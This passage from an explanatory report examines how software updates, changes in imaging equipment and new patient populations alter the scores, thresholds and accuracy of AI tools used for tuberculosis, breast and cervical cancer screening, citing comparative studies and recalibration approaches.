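|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Median score | 28 | 35 | 11 |
| Sensitivity at threshold 40 | 79.8% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| Specificity at threshold 40 | 57.4% | 33.3% | 84.6% |
| Cases missed at threshold 40, out of 99 | 20 | 11 | 33 |
| Share sent for sputum tests at threshold 40 | 27.0% | 45.9% | 10.3% |
| Threshold closest to a radiologist's sensitivity | 40 | 47 | 20 |

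A programme that upgraded from version 6 to version 7 and kept its threshold of 40 would miss 33 of the 99 cases instead of 11. If it screened 100,000 people with the same 1% prevalence, it would miss about 220 more people with TB.

The routine figures would also change, but they would seem to show an improvement. The number of people sent for sputum tests would drop from about 4,550 to 1,020, and the share of them with confirmed TB would rise from about 2% to more than 6%. A control chart of the flag rate would raise an alarm in the first week, but a manager who had heard that the new version was more accurate could easily take the alarm as proof of the better accuracy.

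The previous update, from version 5 to version 6, had the opposite effect. At the same threshold, it would have caught 9 more cases and sent nearly 1,900 more people for sputum tests, so experience with it would not have helped predict the effect of the next one.

The AUROC did not reveal the problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a new version halved every score, someone who had scored 60 would score 30 but still rank above the same people, so the AUROC would stay the same. At a threshold of 40, however, the software would now flag only people who had previously scored 80 or more. CAD4TB's scores changed less evenly, but the effect was similar.

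Most of the difference in sensitivity disappeared when Fehr and colleagues gave each version its own threshold, chosen to match a senior radiologist who detected 80.8% of cases. Version 6 detected 82.8% at a threshold of 47, and version 7 detected 79.8% at a threshold of 20. Version 7 still sent 33.5% of people for sputum tests, compared with 23.7% for version 6, so this programme would not have benefited from the upgrade even with a suitable threshold.

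Partial verification probably inflates all these sensitivities, because people without symptoms who scored 25 or less on version 5 never gave sputum. The inflation may be greatest for version 5, since its scores helped decide who had the sputum test.

### When the new version is better

Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, found much larger gains in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Three screening centres there had asked everyone for sputum, whatever their X-ray looked like. The researchers ran two versions each of CAD4TB and Qure.ai's qXR on 12,890 of the X-rays, 4,308 of them from people with TB. The AUROC rose from 0.823 to 0.903 between versions 6 and 7 of CAD4TB, and from 0.872 to 0.906 between versions 2 and 3 of qXR. Both new versions, but neither old one, met WHO's target of at least 90% sensitivity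 and 70% specificity for a TB triage test.

Although version 7 of CAD4TB was better than version 6, it would have missed more people with TB at an unchanged threshold. At a threshold of 60, version 6 caught 92% of cases and version 7 caught 88%. In a group of 20,000 adults modelled by Qin and colleagues, 19% of whom had TB, the upgrade would save some 2,400 sputum tests and miss about 150 more cases. A programme using qXR could have upgraded without changing its threshold. At a threshold of 50, sensitivity barely changed (93.0% and 92.5%), while the share of people spared a sputum test rose from 50.9% to 57.8%.

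A third comparison of CAD4TB versions 6 and 7, *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), used X-rays from 6,524 people in South Africa and Lesotho, 288 of whom had TB. The AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.87, a gain of 0.04, compared with 0.08 in Dhaka and 0.01 in KwaZulu-Natal, where chance could explain the difference. With only 99 cases there, Fehr and colleagues could have missed a modest gain, though probably not one as large as Dhaka's. The populations also differed. Everyone in the Dhaka collection had symptoms, and private doctors had referred three-quarters of them, whereas the KwaZulu-Natal camp screened ordinary residents.

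In Vietnam, a software update raised the scores. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared versions 3.1.0.0 and 3.9.0.1 of the South Korean company Lunit's software on X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had TB. At a threshold of 0.217, on a scale from 0 to 1, the old version flagged 1,568 people, including 253 with TB, and the new version flagged 2,138, including 270 with TB. The update would mean 570 more sputum tests to find 17 more cases, which could overwhelm a small laboratory.

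Codlin and colleagues then raised the new version's threshold to 0.480, where it caught 253 cases, the same number as the old version. It flagged 1,633 people, slightly more than the old version, but the difference could have been due to chance. The new version's AUROC was nevertheless significantly higher, at 0.78 compared with 0.76. The AUROC covers every possible threshold, and the improvement came mostly at thresholds that catch between 25% and 75% of cases, which few screening programmes would want to use.

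The table below gives the threshold at which each version caught about 90% of cases, and its specificity there.

| Images from | Product and versions | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhaka | CAD4TB, 6 and 7 | 62 (specificity 61.4%) | 50 (specificity 72.8%) |
| Dhaka | qXR, 2 and 3 | 61 (specificity 66.8%) | 60 (specificity 74.2%) |
| South Africa and Lesotho | CAD4TB, 6 and 7 | 52 (specificity 55%) | 21 (specificity 65%) |
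| Ho Chi Minh City | Lunit, 3.1 and 3.9 | 0.217 (specificity 45.8%) | 0.480 (specificity 43.2%) |

No simple formula converts an old CAD4TB threshold into a new one. The same update required lowering the threshold by 12 points in Dhaka and by 31 points in South Africa and Lesotho. *Comparative analysis of the impact of portable digital X-ray on TB screening* notes that suppliers publish operating thresholds for each version, and describes a Nigerian programme that used version 7 with a threshold of 50. That threshold would have caught 90% of cases in Dhaka but at most two-thirds in KwaZulu-Natal, where even a threshold of 40 missed a third.

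A default threshold can also lead to unnecessary tests. In *Accuracy of digital chest x-ray analysis with artificial intelligence software*, a study of hospital patients in Lima, Peru, version 4 of qXR had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 32% at the supplier's threshold of 0.5. A threshold set for 90% sensitivity raised specificity to 44%.

### An update can change who benefits

People who have had TB often have scarred lungs, and old scars are hard for CAD products to distinguish from active disease. The new versions improved most in this group. Among people with a history of TB, the AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73 for Lunit's product in Vietnam and from 0.68 to 0.76 for CAD4TB in South Africa and Lesotho. Among everyone else, it stayed at 0.81 in Vietnam and rose from 0.87 to 0.89 in the African data.

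The figures from Nzimande and colleagues also show a drawback of the update from version 6 of CAD4TB to version 7. With version 6, nearly the same threshold caught 90% of cases in both groups, 51 for people who had had TB and 52 for the others. With version 7, the thresholds were 38 and 16. A programme that set a single threshold of about 21 to catch 90% of cases overall would catch more than 90% among people with a history of TB and less than 90% among those without. An average across all patients would not show this gap, which was absent at version 6's overall threshold.

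### Mammograms with a known future

Mammogram archives have an advantage over the TB collections because cancer registries have since recorded many of the cancers that screening missed. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on 117,709 examinations from Norway's national programme between 2009 and 2018. Radiologists had found 737 cancers at these screenings, and another 200 were interval cancers. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, with 10 for the highest risk.

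The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the 737 cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. It did no better on the 200 interval cancers, giving a score of 10 to 89 of them, compared with 90 for the old version. Radiologists had found all the screen-detected cancers without AI, so the update mainly made the software better at flagging cancers they could already see. That improvement still matters where AI replaces one of two human readers, but it gives little reason to expect fewer interval cancers.

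The totals also don't show how many cancers changed category between versions. Among the cancers found at screening, 58 rose to a score of 10 and 11 dropped below it. If the versions were equally good, the 69 changes should split about evenly, so a split of 58 to 11 is strong evidence of improvement. Three of the 11 that dropped had looked at least moderately suspicious to both radiologists. Among the interval cancers, 23 rose and 24 dropped, so the total barely changed even though nearly a quarter of these women changed category.

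Changes at the low end of the scale matter to programmes that have only one radiologist read low-scoring images. The number of screen-detected cancers with a score of 7 or below fell from 32 to 10, while interval cancers in that range rose from 61 to 67. Denmark's Capital Region has made a similar software upgrade since it measured its baseline. The Norwegian results suggest that this baseline no longer describes the region's software well, probably because the new version is better.

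The improvement may come with some additional false alarms. Version 2.1 scored 642 more examinations as 10 than version 1.7 did. In the original screening, radiologists had recalled 3,071 women who turned out not to have cancer, and the number of these women who scored 10 rose from 774 to 963. Re-reading the images can't show how many more women radiologists would recall after seeing such scores, because that depends on staff behaviour. The evidence is also limited to images from two centres and one manufacturer's machines.

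Britain already has a collection of test images that could serve as a routine check on AI software. In a quality scheme called PERFORMS, everyone who reads mammograms for the NHS screening programme also reads sets of 60 difficult cases with known answers. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) describes ten of these sets, which contain 600 cases and 328 cancerous lesions. Experts outlined each lesion using biopsy reports, and women without cancer had a normal follow-up after three years. A radiologist checked all the lesions again in 2023. Lunit's mammography software then read the cases, none of which it had seen in training, and its results could be compared with those of 1,258 human readers. Lunit funded the work but had no part in producing it.

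The Nottingham group also ran two consecutive versions of Lunit's mammography software on the ten sets. The AUROC was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new, and specificity rose from 87.4% to 88.2%. Neither the AUROC nor sensitivity differed significantly. A check like this takes days instead of years. It is better at catching a serious fault than at predicting the recall rate in live screening, because more than a quarter of the breasts in the sets contain cancer.

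### What a reference image set needs

A TB programme could build its own reference set of X-rays with known sputum results. Before each update, staff would run the new version on the set, find the threshold that restores the old sensitivity, and check how many people the software flags at that threshold. They would also look at the people whom only one version caught, since the Norwegian totals show that an average can hide large differences in individual results.

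A shortcut is to run the new version on recent X-rays without test results and choose the threshold that keeps the flag rate unchanged. This keeps the laboratory's workload steady, but the programme may miss more cases. In KwaZulu-Natal, version 6 at a threshold of 47 flagged 23.7% of people and caught 82.8% of cases. Version 7 flagged 33.5% at a threshold of 20 and 10.3% at 40, so it would match version 6's flag rate at a threshold somewhere between the two. Its sensitivity would then be between 66.7% and 79.8%, so it would miss more cases than version 6.

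The image set must include people whom the old software or a radiologist would have cleared. The Vietnamese collection mostly lacks them, because staff tested only 3,231 of the 30,135 people screened, and nearly all of those tested had X-rays that looked like TB to a radiologist. Codlin and colleagues warn against using the collection to choose a threshold for live screening. Testing a random sample of everyone screened would avoid this problem, but it takes thousands of sputum tests, and even 100 TB cases leave a wide margin of error. The 79.8% sensitivity of version 7 in KwaZulu-Natal has a 95% confidence interval from 70.5% to 87.2%.

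The supplier should not have the images either. If they end up in the training data, the next version will do better on the set than in the clinic. Qin and colleagues ran the software on their own server and gave developers no access, whereas the team in Vietnam sent its X-rays to Lunit, which returned the scores. The Vietnamese results may be sound, but a programme that wants to test the next update on the same images has good reason not to share them. It also needs to add recent images, or the set will gradually stop matching its current population and equipment.

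Fehr and colleagues leave open whether re-reading old images can replace a new pilot study after every update. For an update that changes only the software, a recent, representative set of images should be enough to choose a threshold. The first weeks of live use would then show whether the flag rate matches the prediction.

### Frequent updates or frozen versions

The best argument for updating is that new versions are often better. At 90% sensitivity, version 7 of CAD4TB would spare about 114 more of every 1,000 healthy people in Dhaka a needless sputum test than version 6 would, and about 100 more in South Africa and Lesotho. The gains for people with scarred lungs address a known weakness that changing the threshold could not fix. Accuracy can also change when a programme keeps an old version, because the equipment and the people screened keep changing.

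The argument for freezing is that an update makes existing evidence out of date. The local threshold, the baseline and the published studies all apply to the old version, and Qin and colleagues recommend evaluating a new version as if it were a new product. An update may also bring no improvement, so a programme could pay for recalibration without any benefit. Of the five TB comparisons between consecutive versions that start from version 6 of CAD4TB, version 2 of qXR or version 3.1 of Lunit's product, three found higher specificity at about the same sensitivity and two found no benefit.

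A compromise is to freeze the software version between planned updates. The UK's *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS breast screening programme* favours periodic, system-wide updates after an evaluation rather than software that learns continuously. It does not require a new application for routine upgrades that do not fundamentally alter performance. According to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), regulators in Europe and the United States are also moving to allow planned updates without fresh approval, provided that manufacturers describe their retraining and monitor quality.

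Version numbers are a poor guide to which upgrades are routine. Lunit's small-looking update from 3.1 to 3.9 raised the median score from 0.35 to 0.61, whereas the old threshold for qXR still worked after the move from version 2 to version 3. Suppliers often treat what they have changed as a trade secret. A German breast-screening study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, used version 1.7.3 of Transpara without recalibration because the manufacturer said that its algorithm was the same as in version 1.7.0. That may well be true, and running both versions on a few thousand stored images would have settled the question without any new biopsies.

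The evidence favours keeping the current version until re-reading the same images shows that the new one is better at the threshold the programme would use. All sites can then change versions on a known date, using the new threshold from the first day and keeping the old version available in case something goes wrong. The programme needs a contract that lets it refuse or delay an update, because new versions, as Qin and colleagues describe them, roll out automatically to users worldwide.

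Many programmes can't afford to maintain thousands of tested images. Qin and colleagues propose an independent centre that would quickly evaluate each new version on images from several regions. The centre could stop a bad update before it reached anyone and publish how much the scores had changed. It could not set every programme's threshold, because the same CAD4TB update required very different corrections in Dhaka and in southern Africa.

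## The same AI on different equipment

An AI's scores can change even when its version stays the same, because the X-ray machines and cameras that supply its images have their own settings and software, which can also change. Re-running the AI on stored images can't detect this, because those images were taken before the equipment changed.

### How equipment changes an image

In digital mammography, X-rays pass through the breast to a detector, which turns them into a grid of numbers, one for each pixel. Detectors differ between manufacturers. *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* (Hickman, Gomes and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hologic and Siemens machines use selenium and have pixels 70 micrometres wide, while GE machines use caesium iodide and have pixels 100 micrometres wide. A speck of calcium, which can be an early sign of cancer,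 therefore covers about twice as many pixels on a Hologic image as on a GE one. Images also get grainier as the X-ray dose falls.

The machine's own software then processes the image for human viewing by reducing noise, sharpening edges and adjusting contrast. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) explain in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* that AI companies design their products for these processed images, largely because hospitals rarely keep the unprocessed ones.

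Sharpening an image can affect an AI even when people barely notice the change. A simple method compares each pixel with the average of its two neighbours and adds the difference to the pixel. Suppose part of a row has brightness values of 100, 100, 110 and 110, on a scale that runs to 4,095. The second pixel is 5 below the average of its neighbours, so it drops to 95. The third is 5 above, so it rises to 115. The step between them has doubled from 10 to 20, but that is only half a percent of the full scale, and a radiologist would probably see the same faint edge. But an AI's neural network starts by calculating differences between nearby pixels all over the image. If most of those differences grow at once, the final score can change a lot.

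File compression can have the opposite effect, because common formats such as JPEG save space by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice.

Desai, Befano and colleagues (2021), in *The development of "automated visual evaluation" for cervical cancer screening*, list lighting, the camera and the camera's own processing among the things that affect photographs of the cervix. Without a check on image quality, their AI gave negative results for a badly blurred photograph and for one that didn't show a cervix.

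National programmes contain a lot of this variation. Mackenzie and colleagues collected the settings of 498 British mammography machines between January 2023 and February 2024. They found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of its software. The five screening units with Fujifilm machines each used different processing settings. Some Siemens machines ran at 150% of the standard dose. The audit did not test how these differences affected an AI's scores.

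An AI's training images may also come mostly from older machines. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes a collection of about 40,000 mammography examinations, 45.8% of which came from one software configuration of the Hologic Lorad Selenia. Software versions 1.7 and 1.8 of its successor, the Selenia Dimensions, supplied only 1.8% and 2.5%.

### An upgrade that tripled the AI's recall rate

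De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) found in *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance* that those two versions caused problems in Scotland. They ran a commercial AI called Mia on mammograms taken in the Grampian region between April 2016 and March 2019. The study was retrospective and human readers had already decided which women to recall, so the AI's "recall rate" is the share of women it would have recalled.

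The region's five machines were all Selenia Dimensions, a model on which nobody had evaluated Mia. At the supplier's threshold, Mia would have recalled 21,929 of 45,444 women, or 48.3%. The screening service had recalled about 5%.

Mia could still tell images with cancer from images without (AUROC 0.95), but its scores were too high for the threshold. The supplier, Kheiron, therefore used 16,204 examinations from the region to choose a new threshold. When the researchers applied it, they saw that the recall rate on four of the machines jumped at some point and stayed high. Data stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth machine had no upgrade, and Mia itself had not changed.

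Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% before the upgrade and from 23.8% to 38.6% after it. The first human reader's sensitivity and specificity stayed about the same. A change in who attended screening is unlikely to explain the increase, because the machines were upgraded at different times.

Kheiron then set one threshold for each version of the machines' software, 0.2712 for version 1.7 and 0.4319 for version 1.8. The table shows the effect on the 45,444 women, 303 of whom had cancers that the screening service had found.

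| | Women recalled | Screen-detected cancers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, supplier's threshold | 21,929 (48.3%) | 298 (98.3%) |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 5,896 (13.0%) | 277 (91.4%) |
| First human reader | 2,446 (5.4%) | 261 (86.1%) |

Calibration would have avoided about 16,000 recalls and missed 21 more cancers. Mia would also have recalled 47 of the 138 women who later had interval cancers. Its recall rate of 13.0% was still above the 9% that the UK accepts for two readers working together. Kheiron recommends using Mia alongside human readers.

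Many centres would struggle to repeat this exercise. The calibration set included 200 women with confirmed cancer, and the team had to add 35 more because so few of the cancers came from upgraded machines. The evidence covers one product, Mia, in one region, and two of the study's authors worked for Kheiron. Mackenzie and colleagues describe the rise as roughly fourfold and link it to version 1.10 of the machines' software, but the study reports a threefold rise with version 1.8. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar problem with Google's mammography AI, which needed a new threshold after a trial deployment at 12 sites.

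### A machine on which the AI flagged too few women

In Switzerland, the AI's scores were too low. In another retrospective study, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial product, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from the screening programme in the canton of St. Gallen. The programme used three models of machine, and the AI's licence covered all of them. The cancers in the table are the 115 that screening had found and 15 that appeared within a year of a normal result.

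| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Cancers | 74 | 21 | 35 |
| Median score, out of 100 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Flag rate at a shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity at a shared threshold of 23 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Device's own threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Flag rate at its own threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Sensitivity at its own threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

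With one threshold for all three devices, the AI missed 16 of the 115 screen-detected cancers. Twelve of these were on Philips images, which made up a quarter of all images. Radiologists had found all 12, so the signs of cancer were visible to people. The women's age, breast density and family history did not explain the low scores on Philips images. After adjustment for these and other factors, the average score was still about 6 on the Philips device, compared with 16 or 17 on the other two.

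Blum and colleagues then set a separate threshold for each device, choosing the one that maximised the sum of the AI's sensitivity and specificity on that device's images. On Philips images, the AI caught four more of the screen-detected cancers but still missed 8 of 33. On Siemens images, where the new threshold was higher, the AI missed two cancers that it had caught at the shared threshold. Overall, missed screen-detected cancers fell only from 16 to 14. The main benefit was a drop of almost a third in the flag rate, from 18.6% to 12.7%.

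These results are based on few cancers. The 65.7% sensitivity on Philips images represents 23 of 35 cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 47.8% to 80.9%. Even so, the gap between Philips and the other two devices at the shared threshold is unlikely to be due to chance, though the smaller gap that remained with separate thresholds could be. The researchers had too few cancers to test the new thresholds on separate data, so the sensitivities at those thresholds are probably somewhat too high.

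The most likely cause is a lack of suitable training images. An executive at iCAD, the supplier, told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company has not published the details. Differences in image quality or in how women were positioned could also have contributed.

Low scores can also mislead radiologists. A radiologist who reads images from all three devices may learn to see a score of 28 as normal, but 28 was the median score for screen-detected cancers on the Philips device. The median on the other two devices was about 75.

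### Too many flags cause complaints, too few look efficient

If Mia had been making live decisions in Scotland, the effect of the upgrade would have been easy to notice. A clinic that usually examined 100 recalled women a month would suddenly have had about 300. Someone would have asked why waiting times were growing.

After a fall by the same factor, the clinic would see only 33 women. Waiting times would shrink, and nobody would have a reason to complain. A second human reader might still catch some of the missed cancers, but many TB programmes use CAD because they have no readers to spare.

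The Swiss figures show that such a fall can look like an improvement. At the shared threshold, the AI missed a third of the cancers on the Philips device, but about one in 13 women it flagged there had cancer, compared with one in 41 on the Siemens device and one in 61 on the GE device. A manager who saw only the flags and confirmed cancers would conclude that the AI worked best on the Philips device, where it created the least work and its flags were right most often. The update of CAD4TB in KwaZulu-Natal had the same misleading effect.

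A control chart of the flag rate can still detect such a fall. Suppose a machine screens 100 women a week and the AI normally flags 23% of them. The usual control limits are about 10% and 36%, so a drop to 5% would almost always cross the lower limit in the first week.

This only works if the programme keeps a separate chart for each machine. In the Swiss data, the flag rate was 23.3% on the Siemens and GE devices together and 18.6% once the Philips images were included. A manager could easily attribute that difference to which women attended. Staff also have to investigate a fall as seriously as a rise. The Philips device's 5% would have looked normal on a chart that compares a machine only with its own past, because the rate was low from the start. Comparing machines with one another would have revealed the problem, provided that they screened similar women.

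### When a new threshold is not enough

In Scotland, the AI still ranked women well, so new thresholds solved most of the problem, but sometimes a change of equipment damages the ranking itself.

Hickman and colleagues showed this with models they trained to recognise dense breasts, which are harder to screen and carry a higher risk of cancer. One model trained only on Hologic images and another only on GE images, each from 2,169 women. The Hologic model had an AUROC of 0.98 on new Hologic images and 0.90 on Siemens images, but only 0.56 on GE images, where guessing would give 0.50. The GE model scored 0.97 on GE images, and 0.68 and 0.63 on the other two makes. Five more models trained on other sets of Hologic images all scored between 0.97 and 0.98 on that make, so chance variation in training can't explain such large drops.

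A model trained on an equal mix of images from all three makes did best overall, though it was still weaker on GE images. The Hologic model may have worked reasonably well on Siemens images because the two makes share a type of detector, but differences in processing could also explain it. The experiment concerns density, which depends on the brightness of large areas of the image, so cancer detection may be affected differently.

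A change of camera can harm AI performance just as much in cervical screening. *Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening* (Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a model that sorts photographs into normal, indeterminate, and precancer or cancer. Its training images came from a specialised cervical camera and from digital single-lens reflex cameras. The researchers then tested it on cervical photographs from 580 women in six countries, all taken with Samsung Galaxy J8 smartphones.

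The AUROC for telling precancer or cancer from everything else fell from 0.82 on the familiar cameras to 0.60 on the phone, and the AUROC for telling normal from everything else fell from 0.88 to 0.65. The model did not classify any phone images as normal.

To measure the effect of a new country, the team retrained the model with phone images from five of the countries and tested it on the sixth, Bolivia. The AUROC was 0.79 for precancer or cancer and 0.70 for normal. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that a new device reduces the model's performance more than a new country does. The results for precancer support this, but the evidence is thin. The Bolivian test included only 88 women, 15 of whom had precancer or cancer, and the AUROC of 0.70 for normal is not much better than 0.65. The phone test also changed both the camera and the countries at the same time.

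Retraining with phone images helped. The team added the images in stages and tested each new model on 230 other women. With images from 65 women, 13 of them with precancer or cancer, the model put 65.7% of the test cases in the wrong category. With images from 350 women, 70 of them with precancer or cancer, this fell to 27.8%. Accuracy on images from the original cameras remained high.

A programme in Lusaka, Zambia, needed fewer images to retrain its model. In *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy*, Parham, Egemen and colleagues (2023) started with a similar model and the same type of phone, and the first results were close to random. They then retrained the model with images from 20, 40, 60 or 80 women in each of the three categories. Twenty women per category were too few, but 40 per category (120 in all) gave reasonable results.

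The team then tested the retrained model on other women from the same programme. It assessed phone images of 53 women with severe precancer or cancer, putting 41 in the right category and calling 8 indeterminate and 4 normal. Two photographs of the same woman, taken at the same visit, got the same result 79% of the time. Most women whom the nurses judged normal had no biopsy, so any cases the model missed among them would go undetected.

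Desai and colleagues put the prevalence of precancer at about 1% in the general population. At that rate, a programme would need to screen around 4,000 women to find 40 with precancer or cancer. A retrained model is also a new software version, so the programme has to test it like any other update.

### X-ray machines in tuberculosis screening

The evidence on TB is weaker, partly because few studies compare X-ray machines. Codlin, Dao and colleagues (2021), in *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis*, tested 12 products on X-rays from 1,032 people screened in Ho Chi Minh City, 133 of whom had TB. The X-rays came from two systems, one made by JPI Healthcare and one by DRTECH. The table gives the AUROC on each system for the seven products that did at least as well as a moderately experienced doctor.

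| Product's developer | JPI Healthcare | DRTECH | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OXIPIT | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.006 |
| DeepTek | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.027 |
| Qure.ai | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.072 |
| InferVision | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.118 |
| Delft Imaging | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.514 |
| JF Healthcare | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.791 |
| Lunit | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.790 |

All seven developers had said that their products worked with any X-ray system. Two of the products did significantly worse on the DRTECH images, but only OXIPIT's difference remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for the seven comparisons, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.007.

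Even that difference may come from the people X-rayed rather than the machines. Each system was used on different people, and 19% of those X-rayed on the DRTECH system had TB, compared with 6% on the other. The groups may also have differed in how advanced their disease was or how many people had old scars. X-raying the same people on both systems would show whether the machines caused the difference, but it would expose them to a second dose of radiation.

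Even the products with stable AUROCs may not be safe to move between machines, because their scores could still have been higher on one system than on the other, as Mia's were after the upgrade. A programme would have to compare flag rates and sensitivity at a fixed threshold to rule this out, and the study does not report these separately for the two systems.

### Catching an equipment change in time

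The simplest safeguard is to know when the equipment changes. Each mammogram file has a header that records the machine's model, software version and processing settings, and de Vries and colleagues used this information to trace the jump in recalls. A programme could check the headers automatically and alert staff whenever a new version or setting appears. This wouldn't require biopsies or expert readers, but it would take some technical work. Mackenzie and colleagues found that each manufacturer stores the processing settings in a different place, often as an unexplained string of letters and numbers.

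Ideally, staff should learn of a machine upgrade beforehand, because some can't be reversed. Suppliers' release notes can help, but they don't always list every change. A cautious programme could upgrade one machine first, run the AI silently on its images, and compare the scores with those from the other machines. Scotland's staggered upgrades unintentionally provided such a test.

The programme could test a change in image processing better if it kept some unprocessed images. It could apply the old and new processing to the same X-ray exposures and have the AI score both versions, the same kind of paired comparison that works well for updates to the AI itself. This would cover only upgrades that change just the processing, since a new detector or a different dose would still require new images.

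Another approach is to convert the AI's raw output to a common scale, so that a given number means the same thing on every machine. *Development and evaluation of artificial intelligence tools to estimate volumetric breast density* does this for breast density, with a separate model for each manufacturer and a formula that converts each model's output to the scale of an established product. Density has a measured value to convert to, but for cancer or TB the programme would have to work out how often people with a given score turn out to be ill. It would have to do this separately for each machine, using confirmed cases from that machine.

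## Accuracy in new populations and ordinary clinics

An AI may be less accurate in a district clinic than in the study that led a programme to buy it, even with familiar equipment and unchanged software. The patients and images may differ, or the study may have overestimated the AI's accuracy.

A field accuracy study can measure how well an AI performs in a new population or an ordinary clinic. Researchers enrol everyone who attends, in order of arrival, instead of picking clear examples of illness and health. The clinic's usual staff take the images, and the results include the blurred ones. People whom the AI clears also get the reference test, which is expensive and, if it is a biopsy, unpleasant. Few studies meet all of these conditions.

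### From 85% to 60% in cervical screening

Nurses at eight public clinics in Zambia enrolled 8,204 women between 2019 and 2021 and photographed their cervixes with cheap smartphones. Hu, Mwanahamuntu and colleagues (2024), in *Internal validation of Automated Visual Evaluation (AVE) on smartphone images*, used most of the images from one phone model to develop an AI that recognises precancer, defined as moderately or severely abnormal tissue, and kept a quarter for testing. On the test images, the AI had an AUROC of 0.91, a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 86%. The validation was internal because the training and test images came from women at the same clinics.

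*Performance of an artificial intelligence-based tool for cervical precancer screening* (Phiri and Parham) reports results from government clinics in Malawi, Rwanda, Senegal, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The study included 24,447 eligible women who came for routine screening in 2022 and early 2023. It compared the AI with an HPV test and with a health worker's unaided inspection of the cervix after applying acetic acid. Of the 18,086 women whose final status the team confirmed, 526 (2.9%) had precancer or cancer. The AI's sensitivity was 60.1% and its specificity was 81.9%.

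The table applies the results to 10,000 women, 290 of whom have precancer or cancer.

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided inspection | 36.6% | 94.2% | 106 | 184 | 563 |
| AI | 60.1% | 81.9% | 174 | 116 | 1,758 |
| Either AI or inspection positive | 71.8% | 79.0% | 208 | 82 | 2,039 |
| HPV test | 90.4% | 80.1% | 262 | 28 | 1,932 |

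The AI found many more cases than unaided inspection, but with three times as many false alarms. The HPV test found 50% more cases than the AI, with only about 10% more false alarms. A programme that can afford HPV tests therefore has little reason to use this AI as its first test. For the many low-income countries that can't, the relevant comparison is with unaided inspection.

### Why sensitivity fell by 25 points

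A badly fitted threshold can't explain much of the fall. Hu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on the test data, so chance differences in those data favoured the AI. With more than 1,300 women in the test, this probably added a few points at most. The threshold also can't explain why both sensitivity and specificity were lower in the five countries, because lowering it enough to reduce specificity to 81.9% on the Zambian images would have kept sensitivity at 85% or higher.

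Disease was also more common in the Zambian study, where about a fifth of the women had precancer or cancer, compared with 2.9% in the five countries. A fifth of the Zambian cases were invasive cancer, which is usually easier to see. Hu and colleagues reweighted their results to resemble general screening, which should have removed some of this advantage. HIV is unlikely to explain the difference in accuracy, because it was more common in the Zambian study (54% compared with 39%) and the AI's AUROC among women with HIV was also 0.91.

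Image quality may well have contributed. The Zambian team removed out-of-focus photographs by hand before the test, and a busy clinic may have nobody to do that. Lighting, the quality of the acetic acid and the skill of the staff also vary between clinics. A different phone is a less likely cause. The AI's AUROC fell to 0.79 on another Samsung phone, but the team had analysed images from its main phone model with later field studies in mind.

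The best-supported explanation is that only women in whom nurses saw a suspicious patch had a biopsy in the Zambian study. All the others were counted as healthy, which probably inflated the 85%.

*Accuracy of screening tests for cervical precancer in women living with HIV* (Taghavi, Moono and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this can matter for other tests. The team analysed biopsies from 371 women in Lusaka, Zambia. If a woman had no visible abnormality, the nurse took four samples from set positions around the cervix. The biopsies showed precancer or cancer in 101 women. The team then recalculated each test's sensitivity as if nurses had taken biopsies only from visible abnormalities.

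| Test | Sensitivity with biopsies from everyone | Sensitivity with biopsies from visible abnormalities only |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided inspection | 22.8% | 44.9% |
| Portable magnifying device | 51.5% | 93.9% |
| HPV test | 67.3% | 85.7% |

Specificity changed by less than 3 points for all three tests. The cervical AI shows a similar pattern, with sensitivity 25 points lower in the field study and specificity only 4 points lower. Hu and colleagues also report early signs of lower sensitivity in a follow-up study that referred every HPV-positive woman for biopsy, because some had precancers that nurses couldn't see. The follow-up study may be the five-country study, since the teams overlap.

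Even 60.1% may be too high. In Lusaka, 23 of the 101 women with precancer or cancer tested negative on all three tests. In the five-country study, at least 6,451 of the women with a confirmed status tested negative on the HPV test, the AI and visual inspection. If the team counted them as healthy without a biopsy, the calculation would leave out any disease among them. The study also excluded women whose cervix was hard to see because of an acute infection.

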